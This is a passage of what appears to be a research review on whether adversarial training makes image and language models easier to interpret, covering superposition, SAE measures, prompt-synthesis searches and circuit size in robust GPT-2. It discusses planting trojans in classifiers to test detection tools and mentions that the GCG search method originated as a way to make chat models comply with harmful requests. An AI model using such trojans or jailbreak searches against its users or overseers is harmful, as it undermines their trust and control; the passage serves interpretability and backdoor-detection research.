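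Two passes of ordinary training on the altered images could erode the network's robustness, so the experimenters would have to continue adversarial training while they plant the trojans. The network should still learn the triggers. Each patch measures 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values across three color channels, and if a patch changes each value by a quarter of the full scale, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 28. That is more than nine times the budget of 3.0, and training within the budget does not teach a network to ignore a change of that size. The trojans might work more often in one network than in the other. The experimenters would then have to even out the success rates before comparing the networks, since a trigger that works 30% of the time is probably harder to recover than one that works 98% of the time.

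They would also need more people than the original study. With 100 people per survey, the standard error for a single trojan is up to 5 percentage points, so the two networks would have to differ by about 14 points on that trojan for anyone to be confident that the difference was not due to chance.

A third network, trained with the sensitivity penalty of Moshe and colleagues, would help show whether any benefit comes from adversarial training in particular. Several robust networks with different perturbation budgets would also help, because moderate budgets seem to give the clearest gradients. The tools should include plain gradient ascent, which stands to gain the most from a robust network. Tools with a generator already have a prior and may gain little.

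The robust network's pictures may help less in finding trojans than their clarity suggests. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and Casper and colleagues relabelled roughly 1 in 1,500 of them for each trojan that responds to an object. About 850 photographs with forks therefore carry the label "cicada", alongside up to 1,300 photographs of actual cicadas. A search for the picture that most strongly produces the answer "cicada" could find a cicada instead of a fork. Casper and colleagues generated 100 pictures per trojan and kept the ten that produced the target answer most strongly. With a robust network, all ten might be clear pictures of cicadas.

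## Why would adversarial training make a network's features easier to separate?

Srinivas and colleagues explained the clearer pictures in terms of a classifier's gradients with respect to the input pixels. Clearer gradients would not help researchers split a hidden layer's activations into features. To make those features easier to separate, adversarial training would have to change how the layer stores them.

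The main reason to expect this comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. An attacker can exploit the overlaps between features in superposition, so adversarial training should push the network to reduce those overlaps, which would make the features easier to tell apart.

This argument holds only if overlap between features makes a network easier to attack and adversarial training reduces that overlap. Experiments on very small networks support both claims. The evidence is weaker in ordinary image classifiers, where two groups got apparently opposite results from adversarial training on the same architecture, ResNet-18.

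### How overlapping features help an attacker

The toy network in the 2022 paper takes a list x of n feature values, each between 0 and 1 and usually 0. It compresses them into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to restore the list:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a bias that the network learns for each feature. Column i of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature i, and the overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions. If m is at least n, the network can keep all the directions at right angles, so each restored value depends only on the original value of that feature. Otherwise, some directions must overlap, and each restored value also includes a little of the other features, which is called interference.

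Suppose that 100 other features each overlap the target feature's direction by 0.1, and that an attacker can add a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1. If the attacker uses the whole perturbation to raise one of those features, the target's value shifts by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.1 each, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Each then shifts the target by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 1.0. This is ten times the shift from raising one feature, and the same as the shift from applying the whole perturbation to the target itself.

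Ordinary inputs rarely cause this much interference, because few features are present at once. If three of the 100 are present, each with a value of 0.5, they shift the target by 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A learned bias of −0.2 cancels this, and the ReLU correctly outputs zero for the target. That input has a length of 0.87, so a perturbation of length 1 is larger than the input itself. A perturbation a tenth as long as the input would add about 0.09 and bring the total to 0.24, slightly more than the bias can cancel. The shift that a perturbation of fixed length can cause grows with the square root of the number of overlapping features. With 10,000 of them, the same small perturbation would add about 0.87.

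The attacker does best by splitting the budget between the target and the features that overlap it. In the example with 100 features, this shifts the target by √(1 + 100 × 0.1²) = √2 for each unit of the perturbation's length, compared to 1 in a network without overlap. If the feature directions have length 1 and are spread evenly through the space, the number under the root equals n/m, the number of features per dimension. The toy network's loss is squared error, so the damage from the attack should grow roughly in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

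*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Each attack could change the input by at most a tenth of the average input's length. Attacks that followed the gradient worked badly on very sparse data, because a ReLU that outputs zero 99% of the time gives almost no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

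### Does overlap cause the vulnerability?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a more standard attack, which adds a little noise to the input and then takes one step along the gradient. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied how often each feature appears in the data, from always to a tenth of the time. Rare features seldom appear together, so a network can store more of them, and superposition increases as the data gets sparser.

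Vulnerability increased along with it, except for a dip at the point where the networks store features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not know why the dip occurs. (Their printed formula for features per dimension divides by n, which they define as the number of features. For the results to make sense, it has to divide by the number of hidden units.)

Sparser data also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect. When fewer features are present, more ReLUs output zero, and a ReLU that outputs zero blocks a small attack.

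Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether attacks actually use the overlaps. (This is a later version of the 2025 paper that supplied the place-name example earlier.) In their artificial task, each input contains a group of numbers for each class, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network has to squeeze the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers. For a network this simple, one can calculate the best way to turn a correct answer s into a wrong answer t:

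$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

Here W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions the last layer uses to score the two classes. The attack therefore changes the score of every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between w_t and w_s, including classes unrelated to those two.

Stevinson and colleagues then ran ordinary multi-step gradient attacks, which do not use this formula, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting perturbations and the calculated direction. A similarity of 1 would mean the directions matched exactly, and a random perturbation scores about 0. The attacks scored 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

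Three controls link this to overlap. When the researchers kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's numbers. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

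The last result depends partly on the definition of a successful attack, which must change the network's answer while the same class still has the largest sum. Without overlap, an attack can change the answer in this task only by changing which sum is largest, so no attack can count as successful.

The pattern is less clear in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as expected from the overlaps in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

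Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that accuracy under attack stayed low at every width. If overlap in the last layer were the main cause of vulnerability, the networks with ten dimensions should have been harder to fool. In these networks, overlap in the last layer seems to influence what an attack looks like more than whether it works. The remaining vulnerability could come from overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

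### Does adversarial training reduce the overlap?

*Toy Models of Superposition* also includes a brief attempt at adversarial training, with calculated attacks on randomly chosen features. It reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's. The researchers found this unsatisfying and did not pursue it further.

Gorton and Lewis used a more ordinary method, training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs for 150,000 steps, with perturbations that had a tenth of the input's norm. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In the pair they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one.

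Halving the overlap would help an inspector tell which features are present. Suppose two feature directions overlap by 0.4 and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Someone who reads the activations along the second direction will see 0.4 and cannot tell whether the second feature is weakly present. Reducing the overlap to 0.2 would reduce this false reading to 0.2.

Overlapping features can still be recovered. Shi and colleagues explain that if k features are present at once, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k², while a method that looks for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a number roughly proportional to k. An SAE approximates that search with less computation, so finding a better method might help an inspector as much as retraining the model.

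Gorton and Lewis also graphed the overlaps between features and found strikingly similar structures in robust and standard networks trained at the same sparsity, even though the robust ones had less superposition. If this were also true of larger networks, the features in a robust copy made for study might be arranged roughly as they are in the original model. But the robust networks resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that the particular arrangement affects robustness, as well as the total amount of superposition.

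### Which features does the network drop?

A network can reduce overlap by arranging the same features better or by storing fewer of them. Elimadi (2026), who also ran the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, found in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust toy networks store fewer. The setup was the same as Gorton and Lewis's, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column in W had a length below 0.01. The robust network dropped more features than the standard one at all four sparsity levels tested, which ranged from 78% to 90%. Elimadi chose this range because the two kinds of network behave alike outside it, dropping most features when features are common and keeping all of them when features are very rare.

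Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features in each dataset by 6.0, to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, to represent non-robust ones. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard network dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

Much of this result follows from the choice of 6.0 and 0.2. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input's length. At the sparsest level, a typical input contains about three large features, each with a value near 5.7, so the average input has a length of about 9.4 and the budget is about 0.94. Small features never exceed 0.2, and the seven or so present have a combined length of about 0.5. The attacker can therefore erase every small feature in the input with budget left over, and no network could recover the erased values. The same budget can change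 a large feature by only about a sixth.

The loss is squared error, so ignoring a feature with one-thirtieth the amplitude of another adds only 1/900 as much to the loss. Training therefore also strongly favors dropping small features, because keeping them barely reduces the loss.

The experiment confirms that adversarial training makes a network drop features that the attacker can overwrite completely. It is weaker evidence about real classifiers, where a non-robust feature may help the network find the right answer. Elimadi acknowledges that the planted classes only approximate robust and non-robust features, and that the results can be sensitive to the ratio between their sizes. A better test would spread the amplitudes between 0.2 and 6.0 and give the small features more weight in the loss. If the theory is right, the network should start dropping features at a size that depends on the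 attacker's budget, and should keep some vulnerable features if they are useful enough.

In the paper's first experiment, all features have the same distribution, so none is inherently less robust than another, yet the robust network still dropped more of them. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require two classes of features, is that storing fewer features leaves more room for the rest.

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features are the ones with the most harmful overlaps, but the printed definition of overlap does not measure this. W has 20 rows, one for each hidden unit, and 100 columns, one for each feature. The overlaps between features are the entries of WᵀW, a 100 × 100 table. The paper's fifth equation instead uses WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 table that compares hidden units, so its row totals cannot be used to compare kept features with dropped ones. The text describes adding up overlaps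 for each column, so the equation is probably a misprint and the actual calculation probably used WᵀW.

Even then, the comparison has a problem because the paper rescales W before calculating the overlaps, apparently to give every column a length of 1. A dropped feature's column is shorter than 0.01, so this makes its overlaps at least 100 times larger. The totals for dropped features would then describe the interference those features would cause if the network stored them at full strength, which it does not. These totals can't show that this interference is why the network dropped the features.

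### Evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image classifier, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the four main stages of ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, one trained without attacks and the others trained against attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. One type of SAE could use 8, 16 or 32 directions to reconstruct each activation. With the same number of directions, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

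They interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, since an SAE should do worse when it has more features to cover and the features overlap more. They also write that they cannot think of another change to the network that would lower the error, but at least two others could.

A robust network might use fewer of its dimensions. Suppose the standard network stores 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and the robust network stores 200 features in 100 dimensions. Both have two features per dimension, but an SAE limited to 32 directions can rebuild the smaller set more easily. Alternatively, a standard network's activations might contain more noise that varies from image to image, which no small set of directions can capture. This would fit Srinivas and colleagues' finding that robust networks react less to changes that lead away from real images. Gorton and Lewis adjusted each network's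 activations to the same average and spread, but that would not remove either difference.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that untested confounds limit what can be inferred from the reconstruction error about the number of features and how much they interfere. They cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

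Gorton and Lewis's description of their networks also contains a discrepancy. They give the last stage 2,048 dimensions, which is the size in the larger ResNet-50. ResNet-18's final representation usually has 512, the figure Stevinson and colleagues give. It is unclear whether Gorton and Lewis misstate the sizes or the network.

Gorton and Lewis did a further test on adversarial examples. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features at once. In the last stage, a clean image activated about 126 SAE features on average, and an image altered by a multi-step attack activated about 351. In the earlier stages the multi-step attack raised the count by 12% to 39%, and a single-step attack barely changed the count in the last stage. (The original figure exaggerated these differences because of a plotting bug, which they corrected in September 2025.)

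This fits the theory, but an SAE trained on ordinary activations may use more directions for any unusual input. Comparing these results with those for images altered by random noise, or for unfamiliar photographs, would show how much of the increase comes from the attack.

If the theory is right, lowering superposition in a ResNet should also make it more robust. Gorton and Lewis could not test this because they know of no way to change superposition directly in a real network. In ResNets, they have evidence only that adversarial training affects a proxy for superposition.

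### When robust networks use more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features in another way and got a different answer. They also start by training an SAE on a layer. They then calculate pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to SAE feature i, over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

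$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Entropy measures how evenly the activation is distributed across features. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the estimate of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on toy networks with 20 features and five neurons. Its results had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights. However, the value of F depends on the SAE. If the SAE's sparsity penalty is too weak, F keeps growing as the SAE gets larger, because the SAE splits single features into several. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

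They applied multi-step adversarial training to a range of networks, from single-layer ones to ResNet-18, on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Whether F rose or fell depended on how difficult the task was for the size of the network, whereas *Toy Models of Superposition* implies that it should have fallen every time.

Adversarial training as much as doubled F on tasks with two classes but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten, most of all in the early layers. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training pushed it below its starting value. Larger networks were more likely to gain effective features. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost them on every MNIST task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

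Bereska and colleagues call these two regimes scarcity and abundance. In the scarcity regime, a small network with a hard task has no spare capacity, so it drops features to become robust. In the abundance regime, a large network with an easy task adds features, perhaps as a defence. Both patterns appeared in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers rose to as much as four times the original. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the growth in the late layers disappeared.

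Some of this growth may come from the network using its existing features more evenly. In the layer with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, F would rise from 2.6 to 4 if adversarial training made the network use the same four features equally, even though their number and overlap stayed the same.

The attacked inputs could also contribute, because Bereska and colleagues estimated each network's trend by pooling measurements on clean and attacked images. If attacks activate more SAE features, as Gorton and Lewis found, pooling could push the trend upward. Bereska and colleagues also plot the two kinds of measurement separately. They report that the gap between them varies from negligible to substantial, and that they cannot explain why.

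### Where the results conflict

The table lists the networks, tasks and measures behind each result. It omits Stevinson and colleagues because they left the effect of adversarial training on overlap for future work.

| Source | Network | Task | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | toy, 20 hidden units | restore 100 sparse features | features per dimension | fewer |
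| Elimadi | toy, 20 hidden units | restore 100 sparse features | features dropped | more dropped |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SAE error at fixed sparsity | lower error |
| Bereska and colleagues | one layer, 8 units | MNIST, up to 10 classes | effective features | fewer |
| Bereska and colleagues | one layer, 512 units | MNIST, up to 10 classes | effective features | more |
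| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18, full width | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | effective features | fewer in early layers, more in late ones |

The results for toy networks agree with one another and with those for the smallest image classifiers. This is expected if capacity matters, since a network that has to store 100 features in 20 dimensions has no spare capacity. The original theory predicts that networks that are large for their task should also lose superposition, but Bereska and colleagues find that they often gain effective features instead.

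The two sets of ResNet-18 results may be compatible. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the same network has much less spare capacity when trained on it. By Bereska and colleagues' rule, adversarial training on ImageNet should be more likely to reduce the number of effective features, which would fit Gorton and Lewis's interpretation.

The two measures could also give opposite results for the same pair of networks. Suppose a standard network uses 1,000 SAE features over the whole dataset and 60 on any one image, while a robust network uses 4,000 over the dataset but only 30 on any one image. An SAE limited to 32 directions per image would reconstruct the robust network's activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis would count as less superposition. But the robust network's total activation would be spread over more features, which Bereska and colleagues would count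 as more superposition.

Running both measures on the same networks would distinguish between these explanations. One could train ResNet-18 on subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, with and without attacks, and calculate the SAE error and F for each network. If both measures moved from abundance to scarcity as the number of classes grew, the difference in tasks would explain the conflict. If they disagreed on the same network, at least one would be a poor guide to superposition. Until someone does this, Shi and colleagues seem right to conclude only that shared directions can make a network vulnerable in controlled settings, and to leave open how common or necessary this is in deep networks generally.

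None of these measures directly shows whether the features become easier to understand, which is what an inspector mainly wants to know. Bereska and colleagues note that adversarial training did not always reduce the number of features, as it should have if robust networks were more interpretable only because they represent less. They suggest that robust networks may replace obscure shortcuts with richer features closer to human concepts, or that they become more interpretable only in the scarcity regime.

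The pictures from Engstrom and colleagues support the replacement explanation. They came mostly from a ResNet-50 trained on nine broad categories, a large network with a fairly easy task. If the rule about capacity carries over, that network should have been in the abundance regime, yet adversarial training made its features much clearer. However, nobody has counted its effective features.

It is also hard to say which regime a language model would fall into. A language model has far more capacity than a ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues suggest that very large models may escape the capacity limit entirely. But it also has far more to represent, since it must handle almost any subject people write about.

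## Do the gains carry over to language models?

Most of the evidence that robust models are easier to interpret comes from networks that take pictures or lists of numbers as input. A language model takes tokens, which cannot change by a tiny amount, so developers perturb the embeddings instead. Inspectors have a harder problem, because a person can look at a synthesised picture but a synthesised embedding matches no actual word. They have to find real text that activates the unit they are studying.

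### Why synthesised prompts turn into gibberish

Early attempts followed the gradient in embedding space and then replaced each result with the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that the resulting text may barely activate the target.

Most researchers now build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method originally developed to make chat models comply with harmful requests. GCG represents each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for that token and zeros for the rest. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how much the target would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens, runs a sample of the swaps through the model, keeps the best prompt and repeats.

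GCG does not favour readable text. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) ran it on a small language model, SmolLM-360M. One original prompt was "Ruiz notes that writing also has the power", with the continuation "to change the world". GCG found a prompt after which the model assigned that continuation a higher probability than it did after the original: "Report Global feminism agenda Representatives tell Sacredixties Trying".

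*Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that such gibberish strings often contain tokens related to the target, such as "wiki" when the target is Wikipedia text. But it also found that the activations they produce form a separate cluster from those of natural text. An inspector who relies on gibberish may therefore learn how the model behaves in a state that ordinary text rarely produces.

### Searching for readable prompts

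Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for unlikely text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the prompt t that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\,t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here f(t) is the activation of the target, n is the number of tokens, and H (the cross-entropy) measures how unlikely each token is under a language model m, given the tokens before it. A larger λ penalizes unlikely text more heavily.

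The best λ differs from one target to the next, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. Each round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping single tokens, then picks the best of the 256 variants for each λ. After 300 rounds, the inspector has prompts ranging from fluent ones that activate the target weakly to gibberish that activates it strongly.

For example, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, predict the word "dog". They excluded "dog" from the prompts because the search otherwise often repeated it. One fairly fluent result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", made "dog" the most likely next word by a small margin. The strongest prompt, which begins "canine reading Bh triv", did so by a much larger margin. Its perplexity, the exponential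 of the cross-entropy, was about 19,000, compared with about 40 for a typical passage of the same length.

They also studied a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". EPO found that it also responds to "ejemplo", to the misspelling "exmaple", and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". Most of these would be unlikely to appear in a large collection of ordinary text. But below a certain activation, the neuron responded to many unrelated prompts. The search was also unreliable, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different starting points.

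When Thompson and colleagues looked for fluent prompts targeting random directions in Pythia's activations, searching 100 million tokens of existing text gave slightly better results than EPO. Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues found that real photographs helped people more than synthesised images did.

Later work has tried to make the prompts both fluent and strong. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) collected 715 test tasks and found that current methods struggle to do both. Some of the tasks require inserting a sentence in the middle of a short story to change how the model completes it. In a story about economists judging a healthcare plan, the aim was to make "rash" more likely than "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence ending in "fever headache", which works by evoking the medical meaning of "rash".

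The latest method, ADAPT, comes from Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026). It builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with both GCG swaps and swaps generated by the model. On 486 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of the features and than EPO for 79%.

Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether readable prompts are easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not raise the scores. Scores instead rose with how strongly the prompt activated the feature, with a correlation of 0.65 for GCG. The raters saw an explanation of each feature and real examples, so they were checking for a known pattern, which is easier than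 discovering one.

This result suggests that adversarial training may have less meaningless detail to remove from synthesised text than it did from synthesised images. A search cannot fill a prompt with static, because the smallest possible change to text is a whole token, and many tokens mean something by themselves. For example, a gibberish prompt that activates a feature for the word "little" will probably contain "little" somewhere.

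### Would a robust model make the search easier?

Researchers appear to have tried these methods only on standard models. Robustness could also help by making the gradient a better guide to which token to swap. Cardoso and colleagues found that the gradient is a poor guide in Gemma. Among the GCG swaps that raised an activation, tokens near the top of the gradient's ranking were hardly more common than tokens further down, though the largest gains tended to come from the top. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but swapping a token is a large change, and the prediction fails if the model's response is strongly nonlinear over that distance.

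Adversarial training makes a model's response steadier, but only for perturbations within its budget. The largest budget Elimadi used on GPT-2 was 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times that length apart, or 14 times the budget. So this training doesn't guarantee that the gradient will predict the effect of swapping one token for another.

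Gabrielli and colleagues give further reasons why the method used for images does not transfer directly. An image holds enough information to identify its category, while one token without its sentence carries as little information as one pixel. They reversed the usual approach, training for informative gradients and checking whether robustness followed. In a test on product reviews in four languages, they trained a classifier so that its gradient at one review pointed towards other reviews of the same class. It scored higher than the baseline in all five attack settings, with 25.7% against 8.9% in the setting where the baseline did worst. When they trained the gradient to reproduce the input, the scores fell below the baseline in all five, so the link between gradients and robustness depends on what the gradients point to.

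The closest test of synthesis on a robust text model used CLIP, a pair of networks that give a picture and its caption similar encodings. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched for the words that had produced a caption's encoding. The robust text encoders gave better reconstructions than the standard ones on every measure, and they generally improved with size, which the standard encoders did not do consistently. But recovering a whole caption from the encoder's final output is easier than finding what one hidden feature of a language model responds to.

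### Training GPT-2 twice

Elimadi avoided the problem of synthesis by measuring the activations and circuits of a robust language model directly. Elimadi started from the published GPT-2 Small checkpoint because training from scratch failed. A standard model trained from scratch for 9.9 billion tokens chose the right name in 55.4% of prompts in the Anna-and-Tom task, known as indirect object identification, compared with 99.7% for the published checkpoint. A version trained against a single-step attack learned to resist only that attack, with a loss of 1.20 under it and 24.70 under a ten-step attack.

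Elimadi therefore continued training the published model on the billion tokens of web text, in 1,908 updates. For the robust versions, the program ran a multi-step attack like the one in the frog example, but on the token embeddings and with ten steps, each a quarter of the budget long. The training loss combined clean and attacked text:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

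Elimadi used budgets of 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the average embedding length and set α to 0.2 or 0.5, which gives six robust models alongside one standard model.

Elimadi required each robust model to pass two checks. First, it had to choose the right name in at least 85% of 1,000 prompts, because a circuit for an ability the model had lost would be meaningless. All six models scored above 99%. Second, its losses under the single-step and ten-step attacks had to be within 0.10 nats of each other, because adversarial training sometimes gives a network misleading gradients, which defeat a weak attack but not a stronger one. Four of the six passed this check, and Elimadi chose the one that lost least under attack, with a 10% budget and α = 0.5, as the main comparison.

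These checks don't show whether the robust model also resists hostile text made of real tokens, because the test used the same ten-step attack on embeddings that the models had trained against. Accuracy is also a rough way to match the models when both score above 99%, because one model's margin in favor of the right name could be much smaller than the other's.

### Fewer features to read

Elimadi first trained SAEs on the activations that enter the ninth of GPT-2's twelve blocks. The SAEs for the robust model had a mean squared error of 1.129, which is 2.65% lower than the 1.160 for the standard model. The difference is small, but Elimadi trained three SAEs for each model from different random starting points, and every SAE for the robust model had a lower error than every SAE for the standard one. The gap grows to about 12% when each token's activations are rescaled to the same length,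 so the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

In the Anna-and-Tom prompt, the positions that matter are the three names and the last word. Elimadi counted every SAE feature that was active at any of these positions in the task's prompts, and found 1,612 in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, a reduction of 26%.

Elimadi then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice of name by multiplying the feature's change between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the name margin. Covering 90% of the total contribution took 343 features in the standard model and 276 in the robust one. An inspector would have about a fifth fewer features to read, though 276 is still a lot for such a simple task.

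The count covers distinct features across all the prompts, and both SAEs use about 32 features per token on ordinary text. The robust model could therefore have a lower total because it uses fewer features per prompt or because it reuses the same ones across prompts. Either way, an inspector would have fewer features to review.

Features with fewer side effects would also be easier to understand. Elimadi tested whether the robust model's features have fewer side effects by removing each of the 100 features that contributed most and measuring how much the model's predictions changed over the whole vocabulary, including words unrelated to the two names. The changes were usually a little smaller in the robust model, but they were larger for one of the three SAE pairs.

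Elimadi also measured, without an SAE, how quickly the variation in the activations falls off from the most used direction to the least used. It fell off faster in every robust model, and faster still with stronger training. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that the SAE results reflect a change in the model itself. But it also fits one of the alternative explanations for Gorton and Lewis's results, that a robust network uses fewer of its dimensions without reducing the overlap between features.

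### Why the circuit result depends on faithfulness

The last measure is the size of the circuit for the name task. Elimadi treats GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 other components with 32,491 connections between them. For each connection, the program takes the difference between its values on the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the name margin, averaged over five points between the two prompts. It ranks the connections by the size of this product and calculates the faithfulness of the circuit formed by the top ones. The table shows the results for the main pair.

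| Connections kept | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Which model has the simpler circuit depends on the faithfulness threshold. At 70%, the standard model needs 512 connections and the robust model needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the robust model still needs 1,000 but the standard model needs 4,000, and at 95% the robust model needs 2,000 and the standard model 16,000.

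The reason is that the two curves have different shapes. The standard model does most of the task with its first 1,000 connections, but the next 7,000 add only 4 percentage points. The rest of its behaviour seems to be spread over thousands of weak connections. The robust model's curve rises more slowly at first, but the model comes close to its full behaviour with 2,000 connections. One possible explanation is that adversarial training removes weak dependencies, since each one gives an attacker another way to change the output, but Elimadi did not test this.

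In the earlier example, where the full model's margin ran from −4 to +4, a circuit with 70% faithfulness has a margin of only 1.6 in favor of "Anna", which leaves out most of what the model does. The margin is 2.8 at 85%, the lowest level that Elimadi counts as a circuit, and 3.6 at 95%. The robust model offers no benefit to someone who only wants a rough idea of how the model finds the name. Ruling out other influences on the answer requires high faithfulness, which takes half of all the connections in the standard model, too many to be much of an explanation. The robust model needs 2,000 connections, or 6% of the total, which is still too many to follow by hand.

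The eightfold difference at 95% is less reliable than it looks, because the robust model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 connections but falls back to 0.92 with 4,000. To reach 95% and stay there, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and the standard model needs 16,000, a twofold difference. The difference at 90% is still fourfold by this stricter measure, but Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the true ratio at 90% could be anywhere from about two to about eight.

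The robust model's recovered circuit may also be smaller only because the program picks the right connections more often in that model, while missing a small circuit in the standard one. The program ranks connections using gradients, which describe a steady network better than an erratic one. Ranking by size alone also lets in connections that push towards the wrong name, which is probably why some of the smallest circuits have negative faithfulness. One could check the ranking by removing connections one at a time and measuring the effect directly, at least for the few thousand that matter.

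### Weaker and stronger adversarial training

Elimadi repeated the measurements on all seven models. In the table, the SAE errors and feature counts are averages over three SAEs. The errors differ a little from the figures above because they come from a slightly different way of running the SAE. The fourth column is the increase in loss under the ten-step attack. The two models marked with an asterisk failed the check for misleading gradients.

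| Budget | α | SAE error | Loss increase under attack | Active features, name task | Connections for 90% | Connections for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.153 | 1.642 | 1,601 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5%* | 0.2 | 1.132 | 0.655 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%* | 0.2 | 1.128 | 0.556 | 1,408 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.124 | 0.495 | 1,371 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.143 | 0.494 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
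| 7.5% | 0.5 | 1.130 | 0.413 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.126 | 0.362 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

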